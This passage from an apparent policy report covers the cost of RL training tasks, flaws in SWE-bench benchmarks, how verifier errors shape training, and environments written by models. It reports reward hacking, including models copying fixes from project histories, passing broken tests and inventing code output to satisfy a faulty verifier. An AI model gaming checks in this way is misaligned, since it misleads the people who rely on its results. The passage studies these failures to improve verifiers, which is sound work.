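| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

These prices would not stop a government. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks that it extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $5 million to $49 million. That is far more than the $294,000 of chip time used for R1's post-training, but small for a national programme. Sellers may also be willing to deal with developers behind the frontier. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a large American data company, sells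 to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, though an agreement could restrict such sales.

High-quality tasks are harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important requirement. A model might, for example, search for a published solution or copy the fix from a project's later history. One seller said it takes "many many iterations" to prevent this. Several interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, partly because contractors may have a language model do their work.

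Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, and one suggested discarding a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. Tasks made for frontier models may therefore be too hard for a recipient's model. But tasks that frontier developers no longer need could be about right, and a seller that kept the rights could resell them.

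### What a task costs in computing power

Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, has argued that developers should pay more for them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of the attempts a model makes at one task:

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480.

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing power costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend that much practising a task that cost only $100, because a poor task wastes the computing power. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain later heard a somewhat lower range of prices.

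The estimate assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, which is another year of fivefold growth from the average of about 100,000 on frontier tasks at the time. Erdil and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 for the 64 attempts, but DeepSeek's own account gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and it represents the income a developer gives up by using its chips for training instead.

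A recipient may give up much less. If the agreement prevents it from selling the output of its supervised chips, it loses no income by using them for training. If its cost were a tenth of Grok 4's price, the attempts would cost $48 per run, or $240 for five runs. Expensive tasks would then be harder to justify, and the recipient might do better with many cheap ones, even if a large share were useless. It could also make more attempts at hard tasks, since a thousand attempts would cost $750 instead of $7,500.

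However, reinforcement learning needs attempts by the model being trained, so text from the served model could only help to write tasks, check them or supply worked solutions. Cheap attempts also don't make the verifier more accurate, and more attempts give the model more chances to find a flaw in it.

### Errors in two programming benchmarks

Outsiders can rarely inspect the tasks that developers buy, but public benchmarks give some idea of how often the tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024.

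OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. That figure doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because these problems are unusually difficult. But the flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and earlier reviewers had approved them.

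Most of the flaws cause the tests to reject correct fixes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests check for fixes to three.

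OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

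An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Without the thin tests, OpenAI's two totals fall to 23% and 25%, which is close to the audit's estimate.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or knowledge of the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

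Developers build many training tasks in a similar way. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original fix and all such tests passed after it. This check shows that the original fix passes, but not that other correct answers would pass or that wrong ones would fail.

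### How wrong rejections and wrong acceptances affect training

If a test rejects every attempt at a task, the attempts are wasted. If it rejects only some correct attempts, the model learns more slowly and may adopt whatever style the test accepts. A test that accepts wrong attempts is more dangerous, because training makes the model more likely to repeat those mistakes.

When errors are random, reinforcement learning can tolerate many of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the difference

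J = t − f,

where t is again the share of correct answers that pass and f is the share of wrong answers that pass. In their simplified model of GRPO, accuracy rises whenever J is above zero, and errors affect only how long this takes. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. Experiments with a small Qwen model on programming tasks showed the same change of direction at zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation that repeated filtering overcomes random mistakes.

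In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeatable verifier errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can compute exactly, and deliberately added faults to the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to about the usual level |
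| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

A model can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem properly, but to include "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the working they needed. The model seldom triggered some of the verifier's most harmful faults at first, so a recipient that measured the verifier's error rate before training could have missed them.

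Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and also concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35–58% on general science questions. Language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, and one accepted about a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test. In another case, phrases that introduce reasoning misled a judge so easily that 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

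A recipient might use the served model as its judge, so it matters how accurate a judge must be. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a better result with a weak judge. Language models predicted whether Qwen3-8B's programs would pass a set of tests. Qwen3-8B's best score rose from 0.49 to 0.70 with a judge of 4 billion weights and to 0.87 with one of 30 billion, compared with 0.90 when software ran the tests. But the judges could read the tests, which made judging easier, and each result comes from a single run. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells training data.

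Some errors are cheap to fix. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and has a small language model review the answers the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, supervised agents identified about 80% as many broken tasks as the engineers did. A recipient could therefore use the served model to look for faulty tasks, even after its own model has become as strong as the served one.

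### Tasks that anyone can use

A recipient would not have to buy all its tasks and verifiers. Prime Intellect, an American company, runs a public hub for environments. RLVE is a published set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. SWE-smith adds bugs to working software and keeps those that make at least one existing test fail, so any project with a good test suite can supply many tasks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that built environments from 30,000 existing software interfaces.

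Formal mathematics has free proof checkers and public collections of problems. But the formal statements can be wrong, as with AlphaProof's translations. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five formal benchmarks and confirmed 398 of them by machine. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

The main drawback of public tasks is that the provider may already have trained the served model on them, so they are more useful to a recipient training its own base model.

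### Environments written by models

*Terrarium* (2026) notes that an application's logic, starting data and graders usually need custom work, which makes covering many applications expensive. Systems such as Terrarium and *Agent-World* (2026) therefore have language models do much of this work. In the experiments for *Envs-FORGE* (2026), producing 100 command-line task environments that passed automatic checks took between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens. Even at Grok 4's output price, that is less than 50 cents per environment.

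These environments still need to teach the model something. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained one model both to write environments and to solve them:

1. As the designer, the model reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. It also sees earlier environments that taught it something. It then writes a game as a Python program, which includes the rules and the scoring, and a hint that doesn't give away the answer.
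2. Software discards programs that don't run.
3. As the player, the model tries each game with and without the hint.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the player for succeeding. It rewards the designer for games that the player wins about half the time without the hint, and for games in which the hint helps.

The value of the hint is the average score with it minus the average score without it. In one game about audio, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint. The hint's value is near zero if a game is impossible or the player has already mastered it. Unlike the short programs in Absolute Zero, these games can take many turns.

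Liu and colleagues compared this with training on fixed sets of environments. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

| Training environments | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Written in advance by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE's 400 hand-built environments | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
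| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

This setup is closer than R1-Zero's to that of a recipient with a trailing model. The starting models had already been post-trained, and no stronger model wrote the games or hints. But the largest model gained an average of 13 points on the four sets of puzzles and only three on the other tests, including about one point on AIME. Liu and colleagues also used the same eight tests to choose which version of the model to report, which may make the gains look larger. In separate runs with simulated software tools, the same model gained between 4 and 14 points on three tests of tool use.

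The loop depended heavily on outside documents and on its memory of earlier environments. Without the documents, the largest model scored 53.5, and at one point it wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row. Without the memory, it scored 53.2. When Liu and colleagues removed the memory and also stopped training the designer, the score fell to 40.5, well below the starting model's.

They also trained the model on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and the trained model scored 53.0. That set didn't adapt to the player and used no memory, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model was a better designer. But it suggests that a recipient that lost access to the served model could still produce useful environments with its own model.

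Even late in SPADE's training, only about a third of the environments were of useful difficulty. A program that runs can also be wrong about the world. This doesn't matter in an invented game, where the program's rules define what counts as winning. But if an environment for teaching chemistry contained a false formula, the model would learn it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the designer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express.

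### Fields without a cheap check

The supply of good tasks therefore varies a great deal between fields.

| Field | Usual check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and formal proofs | A program or proof checker | Making sure the problem states what its author intended |
| Programming | A test suite | Covering all correct solutions and catching subtle faults |
| Office work | The final state of a simulated application | Building a realistic copy |
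| Medical advice and writing | A list of criteria applied by a judge | Choosing the right criteria and applying them correctly |
| Laboratory science | An experiment | Cost and time |

Kourabi and Patel say a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, or in many cases days. At $500 each, testing 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, about 67 times Mechanize's estimate for the computing power. The recipient would have to pay this again each time it reused the task, because the model would propose new experiments. A simulator would be cheaper, but it would repeat the same mistakes, and a model could learn to exploit them. For some questions, past measurements can provide the correct answers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned from about 170,000 entries in a public database.

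Long projects are difficult to train on, even when the final result is easy to check, because each attempt takes a long time. Scoring intermediate steps would give the model more to learn from, but someone has to decide what counts as a good step.

Human judgement presents a different problem, because a judge can apply a list of criteria accurately and still reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a weak judge became less reliable during training. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge did not become less reliable. But when other judges compared answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions.

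One of the sellers Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. A large supply in one field therefore may not make up for a shortage in another. This matters to a provider worried about a particular danger, because a recipient could probably bootstrap a trailing model further in cyberattack than in biology. Software can check whether an attack on a test computer succeeded, while checking a new biological procedure takes a laboratory.
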